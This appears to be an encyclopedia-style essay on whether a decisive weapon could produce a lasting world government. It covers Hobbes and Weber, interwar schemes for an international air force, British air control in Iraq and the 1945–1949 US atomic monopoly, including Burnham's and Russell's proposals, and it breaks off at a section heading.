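# How a powerful weapon or security technology could lead to a world government, and keep it in power

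## The argument from dangerous weapons to world government

A world government would be a single political authority over all of humanity. Emperors, popes and philosophers have wanted one since ancient times, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes motives as different as the unity of the cosmos under God and the relief of global poverty. One argument for world government is based on the danger of weapons. If a technology allows any state to destroy any other, or allows a few people to kill millions, a world of separately armed states may not last long, and a common authority strong enough to control the technology may be safer. People have made this argument about bombers, atomic bombs, engineered diseases and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

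The same reasoning also gives grounds for alarm. An authority able to disarm every state would have no armed rival. If it governed badly, its subjects might have given up the means to remove it, and the technology that led them to accept it could help its rulers stay in power. The whole argument has the following steps.

1. Some weapon could destroy a state, or much of humanity.
2. As long as no authority stands above states, somebody will sooner or later use that weapon, and no state can protect its people alone.
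3. So, unless disaster comes first, states will hand control of the weapon to a common authority, or the leading state will force such an authority on the rest.
4. An authority with sole control of the weapon leaves everyone else with little means of removing it.
5. So if its rulers turn out badly, their rule could last indefinitely.

The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 4, and neither is obviously true. Step 2 fails if fear of retaliation keeps the peace for a very long time, which it might. Step 4 depends on how much the world's rulers would still need from the people they ruled. Step 3 also leaves out arrangements in which states keep their armies and hand over only some of their powers.

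### Anarchy and the monopoly of force

*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) defines anarchy as the absence of any supreme authority that can use coercion to settle disputes or enforce law. In the study of international relations, the term does not imply disorder. States in anarchy may trade, sign treaties and honour them for decades, but no one has the power to step in when a state breaks one.

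Such a power exists inside a country, and the usual account of it comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. Governments have pursued every sort of aim, so Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, defined the state by its means, as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. By "legitimate" Weber meant that people regard the force as legitimate, whether or not they are right.

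Applied to the whole planet, this is a demanding standard, since every army would need the permission of one body. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, the political scientist Campbell Craig adopts his colleague Alexander Wendt's idea of a world state and treats a monopoly over war-making weapons as its one essential feature. Richard Falk's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires more: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party, complete disarmament of states, a world legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some central leadership.

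The argument from weapons requires less than Falk's list. Here, a world government means a single authority that can enforce its decisions on every state, at least in matters of war and major weapons. It could leave schools, languages and most taxes to the states. An international authority is any body above states with its own powers over a technology, such as the right to inspect factories, and it may have far less power than a world government. Writers often treat the two as the same. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), for instance, counts all support for international authorities that could tackle problems beyond the reach of nation-states as support for world government. But if a powerful state refuses to comply, a world government can force it to, whereas an authority with inspectors and no army can only report the refusal.

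### Hobbes, and why he stopped at the state

The argument from fear to government is much older than the atomic bomb. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published it in *The Leviathan* in 1651, with his own country's civil war in mind. He starts from the claim that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. Two people who want the same thing become enemies. Neither can be sure what the other intends, so it is sensible for each to act first and keep adding to his power until he sees nobody left who could endanger him. Because some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, even those who would have been content with little must expand.

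Hobbes called this condition war, by which he meant a lasting readiness to fight, even when no one is fighting. He compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. While everyone knows that everyone else is ready to fight, nobody farms or builds, because nobody can count on keeping what they produce. Promises do not help, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words". People therefore have reason to hand their power to one man or one assembly, each on condition that the others do so too, and to make that sovereign strong enough to punish whoever breaks the peace.

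Hobbes observed that kings live in this condition. He pictured them as gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another, with guns on their frontiers and spies in neighboring countries. *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* describes how modern realists, who treat world politics as a struggle among states for survival and power, take their picture of anarchy largely from him. This raises the question of why Hobbes did not tell kings to submit to a common sovereign, as he told everyone else to do.

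Part of Hobbes's own answer was that rivalry between states does not cause the misery that individuals suffer without government, because kings uphold the industry of their subjects. A farmer behind a guarded frontier can still bring in the harvest. Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, doubted that a covenant among sovereigns had ever occurred to Hobbes, but found in his premises another reason why sovereigns would not make one. People form states partly to resist attack from outside, and humanity as a whole has no outside attacker.

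Hobbes's own reason depends on how much damage wars between states do, and that can change. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney 2024) points out that a missile can now reach any point on Earth from any other in less than an hour. A government whose cities an enemy could burn in that time can hardly promise its farmers a harvest. The equality premise also fits states better than it once did. In 1651 a small kingdom could not destroy a large one in a surprise attack, but with nuclear weapons even a small state can "kill" a larger one, as Jebari and Adler put it. On the view they report, every state therefore has more to gain than before by submitting to a common power.

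This only partly repairs the analogy between persons and states. A state with missiles on submarines can still hit back after it has been destroyed, unlike Hobbes's man killed in his sleep. Its enemies know this, which gives them a reason for restraint that Hobbes's individuals did not have. There is also still no outside attacker for states to unite against. Much of the case for a voluntary world government depends on whether shared fear of a weapon can unite states as fear of a common enemy once did, and that remains an open question.

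### Agreement and dominance

Hobbes described two ways to gain sovereign power. People may agree to submit to someone in return for protection, or a conqueror may spare his enemies if they obey him. Both have counterparts among states.

In the route by agreement, states give up weapons or powers to a common authority because they fear the technology more than they fear the authority. The French abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a similar arrangement for Europe's princes in 1713, with a permanent congress to judge their quarrels and a joint war against any prince who defied it. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government, under a constitution that nations would approve, with "the sole disposition of offensive weapons" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The obstacle is that each government must disarm before it can be certain that the others have, and a government that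 hid a few weapons would gain enormously if everyone else kept their word. Rousseau thought Saint-Pierre's plan perfectly rational, but he expected that only a revolution could bring it about, and that the revolution might do more harm than the federation would prevent.

In the route by dominance, one state or alliance uses its lead in the technology to impose a common authority on the rest, without needing their consent. The leader needs a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world, and has to use it before rivals catch up. Some weapons may also be poorly suited to imposing such an authority. Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, argues that nuclear weapons make it easier for states to destroy one another while conquest remains hard, and so block the path by which most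 states formed.

Bull found that Hobbes has no ground for preferring a world government founded by agreement to one founded by conquest. A subject whose own sovereign can no longer protect him may submit to a conqueror who will, and if that conqueror were close to ruling the world, a Hobbesian individual would seem bound to submit. Weber's definition of the state includes legitimacy, which Hobbes leaves aside. A conqueror can seize a monopoly of force in a war, but cannot seize legitimacy in the same way. How a world government was founded might therefore affect how it ruled, since one that most of its subjects saw as a single nation's empire would have to rely more heavily on coercion.

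The routes can be hard to tell apart in practice. States may sign a treaty because the strongest power has made refusal dangerous, and a rival may see a treaty as a form of conquest even if the states that drafted it consider it fair.

### An illustrative calculation

Any state deciding whether to join a world government has to weigh the danger of war against the danger of tyranny. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

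Suppose a state faces a 1% chance each year of a war that would destroy half of everything it values. Its chance of avoiding such a war for 50 years is 0.99 to the 50th power, or 60.5%, so its chance of at least one war is 39.5%. Counting only the first war, the expected loss is half of that, or 19.75% of everything the state values. If a common authority cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, the chance of war over 50 years would drop to 4.9% and the expected loss to 2.4%. The authority would therefore reduce the expected loss by about 17.3 percentage points, before accounting for its own expense and other drawbacks.

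Joining has a certain cost, the loss of sovereignty, which we can put at 5%. That leaves 12.3 points to set against the possibility that the authority becomes a tyranny. In general, joining pays when

chance of tyranny × cost of tyranny < loss from war outside − loss from war inside − cost of lost sovereignty.

If the state would lose 60% of what it values under tyranny, joining is worthwhile only if the chance of tyranny is below about 20%. If it would lose everything, the chance must be below about 12%.

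Whether a state should join depends heavily on how destructive the weapon is. If the yearly chance of war is still 1% but a war would destroy only a tenth of what the state values, as a bad war with older weapons might, the expected loss under anarchy is just under 4%. That is less than the state would lose by giving up its sovereignty, so joining would leave it worse off even if the authority were sure to govern well. On numbers like these, Hobbes could have been right to leave the kings of his day as they were, even if Einstein was right to want every state under one government three centuries later, when weapons were far more destructive.

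The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly chance of war, which nobody knows. If that chance is 0.2%, the expected loss from the more destructive war falls to about 4.8%, and joining is again not worthwhile. Deudney thinks the danger is growing, but grants that the question of how likely deterrence is to fail is essentially unanswerable.

The calculation also treats the state as one person with one set of values, but the people who would die in a war are mostly not the people who would lose office, rank or an army if the state gave up its sovereignty. A government may therefore reject a bargain that would be good for its population, or accept one that is good only for itself, particularly if it expects to supply the world's rulers. A tyranny might also harm some nations more than others, so a small or unpopular nation could reasonably judge it far worse than a large one would.

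A more serious problem is that the calculation covers only 50 years. The survivors of a war that destroyed half of a country could rebuild it, but a tyranny that nobody could remove would go on doing harm long after the 50 years ended. A war that killed everyone would be equally permanent. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which losses could later be reversed, and a single percentage for each doesn't show that. The calculation also leaves out the risk of the transition. The yearly chance of war falls to 0.1% only if the other armed states join as well, and trying to bring them in could itself start the war. Craig, who favours a world state, concedes that the change needed to end the nuclear danger might first increase it.

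### The checks that a world ruler would have to overcome

How likely a world government would be to become a tyranny, and how long the tyranny would last, depend on what constrains its rulers. Entrenchment means rulers making themselves very hard to remove, whatever the people they govern want. No ruler has fully achieved this so far, because even the most brutal have depended on other people and had neighbouring states.

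Weber described how rulers depend on the people who serve them. Lasting rule requires a staff that obeys and the material means of using force. Rulers buy the staff's loyalty with pay and honour, and the fear of losing these ultimately ties the staff to them. But a lord whose nobles controlled their own means of war and administration had to share power with them, so lords preferred slaves, household servants, and soldiers whom they fed and armed from their own stores. This dependence still limits rulers in modern states, where soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall, and workers can stop producing what the government lives on. To escape this limit, a ruler needs servants who cannot withhold their cooperation.

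Rebellion is usually the first check on a world government that people think of, but rebels need weapons, secrecy and somewhere to regroup. A government that has already searched the world for hidden bombs will have made all of these scarcer. Succession is a slower check. Rulers age and die, their heirs quarrel, and a successor may drop the predecessor's policies, so even a regime that has crushed every opponent still has to survive changes of leader.

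The last two protections against tyranny are rival states and exit. Other governments can defeat a tyrant, arm his opponents or take in people who flee. Immanuel Kant feared that a world state would remove these protections, and *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* gives his objection in modern form: no outside power could remove a tyranny, rebels would have no foreign support and nowhere to hide, and the oppressed could not escape to a freer country. A world government with a real monopoly of force would have no armed rivals from the start, and people could find refuge only where it allowed them to. The only remaining checks would be the rulers' dependence on their staff, the risk of revolt and the problem of succession.

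Kant himself thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that a "soulless despotism" over the whole world would finally collapse into anarchy. People who now fear a permanent tyranny usually answer that technology has changed since the eighteenth century, and lets a government watch and reach distant subjects as easily as near ones. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* takes a more hopeful reply to Kant from Deudney. Rulers have always used foreign enemies to justify conscription, martial law and the suppression of dissent, and a world government would have none. But it would still face the dangerous technology that was the reason for creating it, and the search for people who might be hiding some could justify such measures just as well.

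## The international air force and rule from the air, 1919–1945

Between the world wars, many people in Britain believed bombers could defeat a country within days or weeks. *World police for world peace* (Holman 2009) traces this theory of the "knock-out blow" to a reaction against the stalemate on the Western Front. Writers such as P. R. C. Groves, a brigadier-general who had represented Britain on aviation questions at Geneva, argued that the quickest way to win a war was to ignore the enemy's army and bomb its cities until civilian morale broke and the government surrendered.

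Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then serving in the cabinet, told Parliament in November 1932 that no city could be defended against bombers, because the sky was so vast that no country could build enough fighters to have a good chance of intercepting them. "The bomber will always get through", he said, and the only defence was to kill more women and children, faster, than the enemy did. If he was right, states were in much the same position as individuals in Hobbes's state of nature, because each had reason to strike first.

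Groves and other writers, mostly conservatives, wanted Britain to match the largest air force within range, while the left generally preferred disarmament. A third group wanted to hand air power to an international body, usually the League of Nations, the association of states founded after the First World War. The League's Covenant left each member to decide whether to join in military action, so a country might be beaten before the others decided. These internationalists concluded that a force had to exist in advance, under a single command. *Technological Internationalism*, by the historian Waqar Zaidi (2021), describes how they hoped to use aircraft to keep the peace, even though aircraft also threatened it.

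They also thought it could be done cheaply. The psychologist William McDougall argued in 1927 that if nations disbanded their own air forces, a fairly small international one could police the world, because resistance to it would be hopeless. A monopoly of force over the whole planet seemed affordable for the first time. But the idea depended on bombers being as powerful as people feared, and the Second World War showed that they were not. Aircraft mattered enormously but, as Holman notes, could not win the war alone.

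### David Davies's police force

The most persistent British campaigner for an international force was David Davies, a rich Welsh philanthropist and former Liberal MP. His book *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* (1930) proposed rebuilding the League around three bodies (Lawry, 2022, *Solving the 'Problem' of the Twentieth Century*). A tribunal of statesmen, lawyers and technical experts would hear claims from states that wanted their borders changed. An executive, with permanent seats for the great powers and rotating seats for smaller countries, would direct a police force. A "high constable" would command the force, and the great powers would take turns filling the post until the League could appoint on merit.

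Davies divided weapons according to their use. A government needs only fairly weak weapons to keep order among its own citizens, and it could keep those. It would hand the more powerful ones, which it needs only to fight other states, to the international force, according to *The Problem of the Twentieth Century*, Aberystwyth University's summary of the book. Davies considered either national contingents that states would mobilise in a crisis or a permanent army, navy and air force. He settled on a combination, with a standing force for rapid action and national units to reinforce it. The force's headquarters and arsenal would be in Palestine, with bases at places such as Gibraltar and Panama.

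Davies relied on rules to prevent misuse of the force. The high constable would answer to the executive, and the force would have no authority to intervene in any member's domestic affairs. But he also insisted that the force be stronger than any possible enemy, including a member state that turned against the League. If the high constable disobeyed orders, or the great powers on the executive agreed to use the force for their own ends, no government would have the weapons to stop them. Lawry calls the result a world state, and it would have been a world government in the sense used here, even though it left internal affairs to the states.

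### The French proposal at Geneva

France proposed a more limited version in February 1932, at the League's disarmament conference in Geneva. The plan, printed in the League of Nations' *Proposals of the French Delegation* (1932), sorted military aircraft by unladen weight and left experts to set the exact limits. States would transfer the heaviest aircraft to the League, which would decide where to station them and organise their command. States could keep medium-weight aircraft only if they promised to lend them to the League for common action against an aggressor, and these aircraft would be under permanent inspection. The lightest would remain fully under national control.

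The French plan would also have let a country that suffered an illegal air bombardment immediately use all its aircraft, including those promised to the League, as long as it notified the League. This would have protected states against a slow or hostile League, but it also meant that the League would have had superior air strength without a monopoly. The League would therefore have been a powerful international authority, but less than a world government.

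It was much less clear who would give the orders. The French said their plan would not work without measures such as compulsory arbitration, a definition of the aggressor and guarantees of quick decisions, but they postponed the details. They supplied some of these in November, in the League of Nations' *Memorandum by the French Delegation* (1932). Within a European system, the League's Council would send help once it had established that an attack had taken place, and it would decide by majority vote. The League normally required unanimity for major decisions, so one member could block action. Majority voting would prevent this, but it also meant that a state could be outvoted on a question of war. By then France was also proposing to abolish bombers.

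Few governments wanted the first plan. The Spectator (1932) objected that it created "an armed super-state", contrary to the whole intention of the Covenant. According to Time's *Arms for Disarmament*, the German delegation asked where the disarmament was in it. Even the French may not have expected the plan to succeed. T. R. Davies (2004), in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*, quotes Louis Aubert, one of the French planners, who privately called it "real as a tactic", meant to win over public opinion. Davies still concludes that France conceded more at the conference than any other great power. Germany demanded equal rights in armaments, France wanted security guarantees before reducing its own arms, and Britain refused to add to the guarantees it had already given. Germany walked out for good in October 1933, and the conference ended the following June.

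### Why control spread to airliners

A ban on bombers would not have removed the danger, because a country could bomb its neighbours from airliners. The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) observed that arming a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. Disarmament would have made airliners a greater threat. A converted airliner was a poor substitute for a real bomber, but if states scrapped their bombers, the country with the most airliners would have the strongest bombing fleet in the world. Groves had pointed out in 1922 that Britain's airlines were weak compared with their Continental rivals.

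The French therefore wanted international unions to own all large transport aircraft. The unions would certify the aircraft, license their crews, set air routes, and divide orders for new aircraft among the member states' factories. The League could requisition the whole fleet at any time. National owners could keep only small aircraft. The French conceded that a weight limit might not be enough to make these harmless, and that a limit on engine power might be needed too. They maintained that none of this affected the essential sovereign rights of states. That is hard to accept, since a government would have lost the right to let its citizens build or fly large aircraft except under international control.

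In 1935 the editor Jonathan Griffin publicised another scheme, which would have given a single company, World Airways, every aircraft and aerodrome in the world. No country could supply more than a tenth of its staff. Ordinary people would buy its shares at post offices, and the company could not insure its property against war, so that shareholders in every country would lose money if any war broke out. In wartime, the states that had signed a disarmament agreement and were not themselves at war could vote, by a two-thirds majority, to send the airliners against an aggressor.

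Plans like these threatened governments' commercial interests as well as their defences. Baldwin told the House of Commons in March 1933 that international control must not hamper the development of aviation (Hansard, 1933). According to Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), British supporters of a strong international aviation body during the Second World War hoped that it would also hold back American airlines, while most American internationalists agreed with their own industry that regulation should be minimal. When a civil industry can quickly produce a weapon, an international body must control the industry as well as the weapon to be effective, and this creates many more opponents. Civil nuclear energy soon presented the same difficulty.

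If an international body did own the airliners, the force that policed them could be much less dangerous. In 1934 Philip Noel Baker, a leading British internationalist, proposed that the League recruit and pay its own European air force of about a thousand aircraft. He estimated that it would cost at most £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe then spent on national air forces. The League would command it through a chief of staff from a small country such as Sweden. Its bases would also be in smaller countries, so that no powerful government could seize them. The force would fly fighters, not bombers, because its only likely opponents would be converted airliners, which good fighters could shoot down.

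Noel Baker relied on physical safeguards, whereas David Davies had relied mainly on rules. Noel Baker's force would have no bombers, so it could not easily terrorise a city, whoever commanded it. But he thought that if an aggressor kept attacking cities, the League would mobilise the world's airliners to bomb the aggressor's own cities. He also based his numbers on the assumption that every state had disarmed. By 1937 Germany and Italy plainly would not join, and L. E. O. Charlton, a former air commodore, calculated that an international force would need about 3,000 aircraft to be a third stronger than the largest remaining national air force.

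### Wells's airmen and the fear of a superstate

In H. G. Wells's novel *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), a war shatters civilisation, and airmen begin to rebuild it through an organisation that controls international transport. This organisation becomes an Air Dictatorship, which governs the world through its monopoly of air power. Rudyard Kipling had imagined something similar in a 1912 story, in which an authoritarian board with a monopoly on aviation runs the world of 2150.

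In Wells's novel the rulers own the aircraft and answer to nobody, so only their own good intentions prevent misuse. Wells made the dictatorship benevolent, and he had a bloodless coup end it and send the dictators into honourable retirement. A novelist can make rulers give way when they are no longer needed, but anyone who argues that weapons could lead to world government needs a reason to expect real rulers to do the same.

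Some of Wells's contemporaries were not troubled by this. Bertrand Russell thought permanent peace required a world government that alone controlled air warfare and owned all aircraft, including civil ones. The communist journalist Tom Wintringham, by contrast, thought only comfortable suburbanites would assume that an international police force would be benevolent, because working-class people had a different experience of the police. The socialist H. N. Brailsford wanted such a force only after a world federation of socialist states had been formed. He expected that the existing League would use one to create "a stifling international despotism".

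J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, made a different objection. He argued that no state would let the League decide questions of war and peace, so the League, or at least Europe, would have to become a federation before it could have an air force. If Spaight was right, fear of bombing and a design for a common authority would not be enough to create one. George Orwell made much the same complaint about Wells in 1941. He conceded that all sensible people largely agreed with Wells about what was desirable, but said that none of the five great military powers would think of submitting to it.

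The force might also have provoked the attacks it was supposed to prevent. The pacifist Helena Swanwick pointed out that a state expecting the League to rule against it would have reason to strike first. Her point follows from the theory of the knock-out blow. If a sudden attack can settle a war, an international force is as tempting a target as a national one.

### Article 45 and the Military Staff Committee

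The Allied victory revived the idea of an international air force. Article 45 of the 1945 United Nations Charter requires members to hold national air-force contingents immediately available for joint enforcement action. Zaidi sees the proposals of the interwar internationalists in it, but it is much weaker than what most of them wanted. The aircraft belong to national air forces, and members keep the rest of their armed forces. The five permanent members of the Security Council can each veto any use of the contingents, so the UN could never have used them against one of the strongest states.

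Even this plan was never carried out. The Charter left the size of the contingents to later agreements. The Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members or their representatives, had to work out the principles. It began work in 1946 and was deadlocked by 1948. The Soviet Union wanted each of the five to contribute equal forces, while the other four would have let each contribute according to its strengths, which would have favoured the United States in the air. They also disagreed about where to base the forces and how soon to withdraw them after an operation. By then, each side was too worried that the other might use the common force for its own purposes to settle the details. Zaidi shows that internationalists had meanwhile moved their hopes from aviation to atomic energy.

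### Air control in Iraq

While the internationalists were drawing up plans, Britain was already using aircraft to rule people without their consent. After the First World War, it governed Iraq under a mandate from the League. Suppressing a revolt there in 1920 took a large army of British and Indian troops, and in 1922 Britain put the Royal Air Force in command of its forces in Iraq and relied much less on the army. When a tribe refused to pay taxes or defied the authorities, officials could send an ultimatum and, if the tribe did not submit, have aircraft bomb its villages and livestock. Aircraft could reach a district in hours, while soldiers on foot might take days.

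Air control strongly influenced the plans for an international air force. According to *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, most observers thought aircraft had policed vast imperial territories cheaply and effectively, which helped convince internationalists that they could do the same for a world organisation. In 1934 Clement Attlee, then deputy leader of the Labour Party, suggested that an international air force take over this work on what he called "the borders of civilisation". But air control also made it harder to bring the bomber under international control, because Britain used bombers to rule its empire and was reluctant to give them up. At Geneva, as T. R. Davies recounts, Britain kept insisting on an exemption for "police bombing" when most other powers, on one historian's account, were ready to abolish bombing aircraft.

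Policing Iraq from the air saved Britain money and lives, but those savings do not measure the harm to Iraqis, and bomber crews could not reliably count the people they killed. Aircraft could punish a village, but they could not collect its taxes, settle its disputes or hold a town. For that, Britain still needed armoured cars, locally recruited troops and an Iraqi king with his own officials and police.

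Iraq is therefore weak evidence that a world government could rule from the air. It does support the narrower claim that people without aircraft or anti-aircraft guns have great difficulty defeating a government that has both. Any of the plans that gave one body a monopoly of air power would have put everyone else in that position. But Britain's pilots, aircraft and money came from outside Iraq, so Iraqis could not ground the air force by refusing to work for it. A world government would have to get all of these from the people it ruled. Wintringham thought workers had no need to fear aircraft, because they made and maintained them. A world government that bombed an industrial city into submission might also destroy factories its own air force depended on, a risk the RAF did not face when it bombed Iraqi villages.

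Britain also had a country to withdraw to if Iraq became too expensive. A world government's rulers would have nowhere to withdraw to, so they might fight much harder to stay in power.

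## The American atomic monopoly and plans for dominance, 1945–1949

From July 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. These four years are the clearest historical test of the route to world government through dominance. Several prominent people wanted the United States to impose a common authority on the world, or to threaten war until other states accepted one, but the American government did neither.

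### Burnham's world empire

James Burnham, an American philosopher and former Marxist, argued for imposing such an authority in *The Struggle for the World* (1947). He imagined two states with atomic weapons, each able to destroy the other at short notice. Each would have reason to strike first, like Hobbes's individuals, even if it expected severe retaliation. Burnham dismissed the hope that fear of retaliation would keep the peace, because he thought most modern wars had begun as attempts to remove a fear. He concluded that someone had to have an absolute monopoly on making, owning and using atomic weapons. Scrapping the bombs would not be enough, since the science and industry that had produced them could produce more.

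Burnham agreed that a world government founded by consent would be the best solution, but he thought it impossible in the time available. Separate states rarely unite voluntarily, and in his view those that do already share a culture and face an outside enemy. Humanity had neither a shared culture nor an outside enemy. Even states with both may not unite, as the Greek city-states failed to do before Rome conquered them. A United Nations commission could not hold the atomic monopoly either, because its member states would remain sovereign and would in practice divide control of the weapons among themselves.

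That left coercion. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had the industry, scientists and population to hold a monopoly, so Burnham expected each to try to dominate the world. He called the result a "world empire", in which one nation would have more than its equal share of power. To show that this need not mean tyranny, he imagined New York and Pennsylvania using bribes, threats and perhaps some fighting to force the other American colonies into a union, and keeping control of its army and foreign policy. A world empire's only essential task would be to preserve the monopoly of atomic and comparable weapons, and it could leave its subjects largely alone in other matters. It would therefore be a world government in the sense used here. Burnham admitted it might become a totalitarian tyranny, but he thought it was the only way to reach a world government in which nations were equal.

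The biography *James Burnham* calls the American empire that Burnham wanted "soft", though it would still have used force on friendly countries if necessary. Burnham proposed a union of the United States, Britain and the British Dominions. Norman Angell, writing in The Spectator (1947), quoted the union's first aim as "not merely to accept, but to compel, the federation of Europe".

In an earlier book, written in 1940, Burnham had predicted that about three superstates would divide the world, because cultural differences and the difficulties of administration and conquest would stop any of them from ruling all of it. He believed the bomb had changed this. But atomic bombs, like the RAF's aircraft in Iraq, could not govern the places they destroyed. Burnham himself argued that a small country with atomic weapons could not conquer the world because it would not have enough people to take control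 after the destruction. He did not ask whether the United States had enough to control the Soviet Union. *The Communist Conspiracy*, a review of his book in Commentary, pointed out that by Burnham's own account America could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years. It would therefore have had to act almost immediately to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, by war or by a threat that the Soviet leaders believed.

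### Russell's ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was ready to make such a threat. *Nuclear Weapons Under Supranational Authority* (Cheneval 2024) quotes his wish for "a single government possessing a monopoly of all the major weapons of war". In October 1945 he proposed a confederation, led by the United States, that would press the Soviet Union to join. If it still refused after being given time to consider, he thought war could be justified, provided the confederation was democratic, could win without exhausting itself, and fought to make later wars less likely. The Soviet Union could have remained communist, but would have lost the right to arm itself and make war. In December 1947 Russell told an audience in London that a powerful alliance should give the Soviet Union a choice between joining and war, and he was inclined to think it would join.

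Scholars disagree about whether this amounted to advocating preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, calls it conditional preventive war, and considers it morally different from an unconditional call to attack because Russell expected the threat to work. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, rejects the label altogether. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession but is not asking for an execution. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell did advocate preventive war. Lackey had argued earlier that the condition made almost no difference, since the ultimatum required the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty.

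Perkins and Blitz are right that Russell hoped to avoid war. But a government that followed his advice would have had to be ready to fight, because, as Russell said in 1959, "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

During 1948, after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, Russell became less confident that the threat would work. That May he wrote to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." In November, answering a question at Westminster School in London, he said that if the Soviet Union kept up its aggressive policy, war before it had atomic bombs would be better than war afterwards, and that submission was unthinkable. Newspapers reported that he had called for immediate war, which he denied. Blitz points out that in the same talk Russell recommended making the West so strong that the Soviet leaders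 would see they could not win a war. This supports Russell's denial. But in an article in April he had written that he did not believe anyone could persuade them of this, so he expected a war.

Russell's later statements are hard to reconcile. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". In 1959, when the BBC asked whether he had advocated a preventive war, he said it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it. He said he had forgotten his earlier views until Marseille published the letter in 1954. Perkins doubts this, because in 1951 Russell had publicly admitted that he once hoped threats would make the Soviet Union accept international control. Perkins guesses, plausibly, that Russell, who by the late 1950s was a leader of the peace movement, wanted to draw attention away from how harsh the letter was.

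Russell argued for an ultimatum by comparing a war soon with a worse war later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union has a 50% chance of refusing, and that refusal leads to a war that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is 5 million lives. If a later war between two states with large arsenals would kill 200 million, the ultimatum leads to fewer expected deaths as long as the chance of that later war is above 2.5%. Russell thought the later war was close to certain without a world government, so on his assumptions the case for an ultimatum was overwhelming.

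The calculation ignores the possibility that a public ultimatum might itself make refusal more likely. The American diplomat George Kennan warned in 1947 that threatening gestures could make it too damaging for Soviet leaders to yield, even if common sense told them to. Blitz considers it a weakness that Russell never answered Kennan. The calculation also assumes that the early war would prevent the later one. If the United States destroyed Soviet cities but could not stop the survivors from building bombs, the world would suffer the first war and still face the second. The argument therefore depends on what the American arsenal could have achieved.

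### What the arsenal could do

The number of bombs was secret, and neither Burnham nor Russell knew how small it was. The table compares the official count, which the US Department of Energy (DOE) released in 1993, with the higher count in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Bombs (DOE) | Total explosive power in megatons (DOE) | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
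| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The United States could have used fewer bombs at short notice than even the lower count suggests. In April 1947 it probably had parts for seven bombs, and none was fully assembled. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, each bomb weighed more than five tons, and trained technicians needed almost a day to put one together. Until 1948 the Air Force had only about thirty bombers modified to carry them, all at one base in New Mexico. These bombers could not reach most Soviet cities and return without overseas bases.

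Just over a month after Hiroshima, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466. By the official count, the stockpile did not exceed 123 until 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

The war plans also required more bombs than the country had. *How the West Almost Turned the Cold War Hot*, a popular history, describes a 1947 plan called Broiler to destroy 24 Soviet cities and a later plan called Trojan to destroy 70. The official count was 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948, too few to drop even one on each city. On Gartner's numbers, there would have been just enough if nearly every bomber had reached its target. Perkins cites these plans as evidence that the Pentagon favoured a surprise attack. But military staffs also plan wars that their governments do not intend to start, so the plans are much better evidence of American capabilities than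 of American intentions.

In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million, and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% if every bomb reached its target. The committee did not expect this alone to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to seriously weaken its leaders' control over the population. It also expected the attack to do little to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

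That army was the Soviet Union's main answer to the bomb. Western intelligence estimated that it had about 175 divisions. Many of them were well below full strength, but the United States had sent most of its own soldiers home after 1945. The Soviet Union could therefore have responded to an American attack by conquering America's European allies. Even after a victory, the United States would have had to occupy or at least inspect the largest country in the world for as long as it wanted to keep its monopoly. Russell's prediction that an early war would end "fairly swiftly and inevitably in a Western victory" looks far too optimistic, at least if victory meant a world government.

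The Berlin blockade suggests that an atomic threat alone would not have made Stalin give up his army, though Soviet leaders did not know exactly how many bombs America had, and a bluff might have worked. From June 1948 to May 1949, the Soviet Union cut off land access to the western half of the city despite the American monopoly. The United States supplied the city by air and sent bombers to Britain as a warning, though none of them could carry atomic bombs. The blockade ended without giving Stalin what he wanted, but the bomb had not deterred him from starting it. Giving up his army would have been much harder for him to accept than reopening the roads to Berlin.

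### Why Washington did not try

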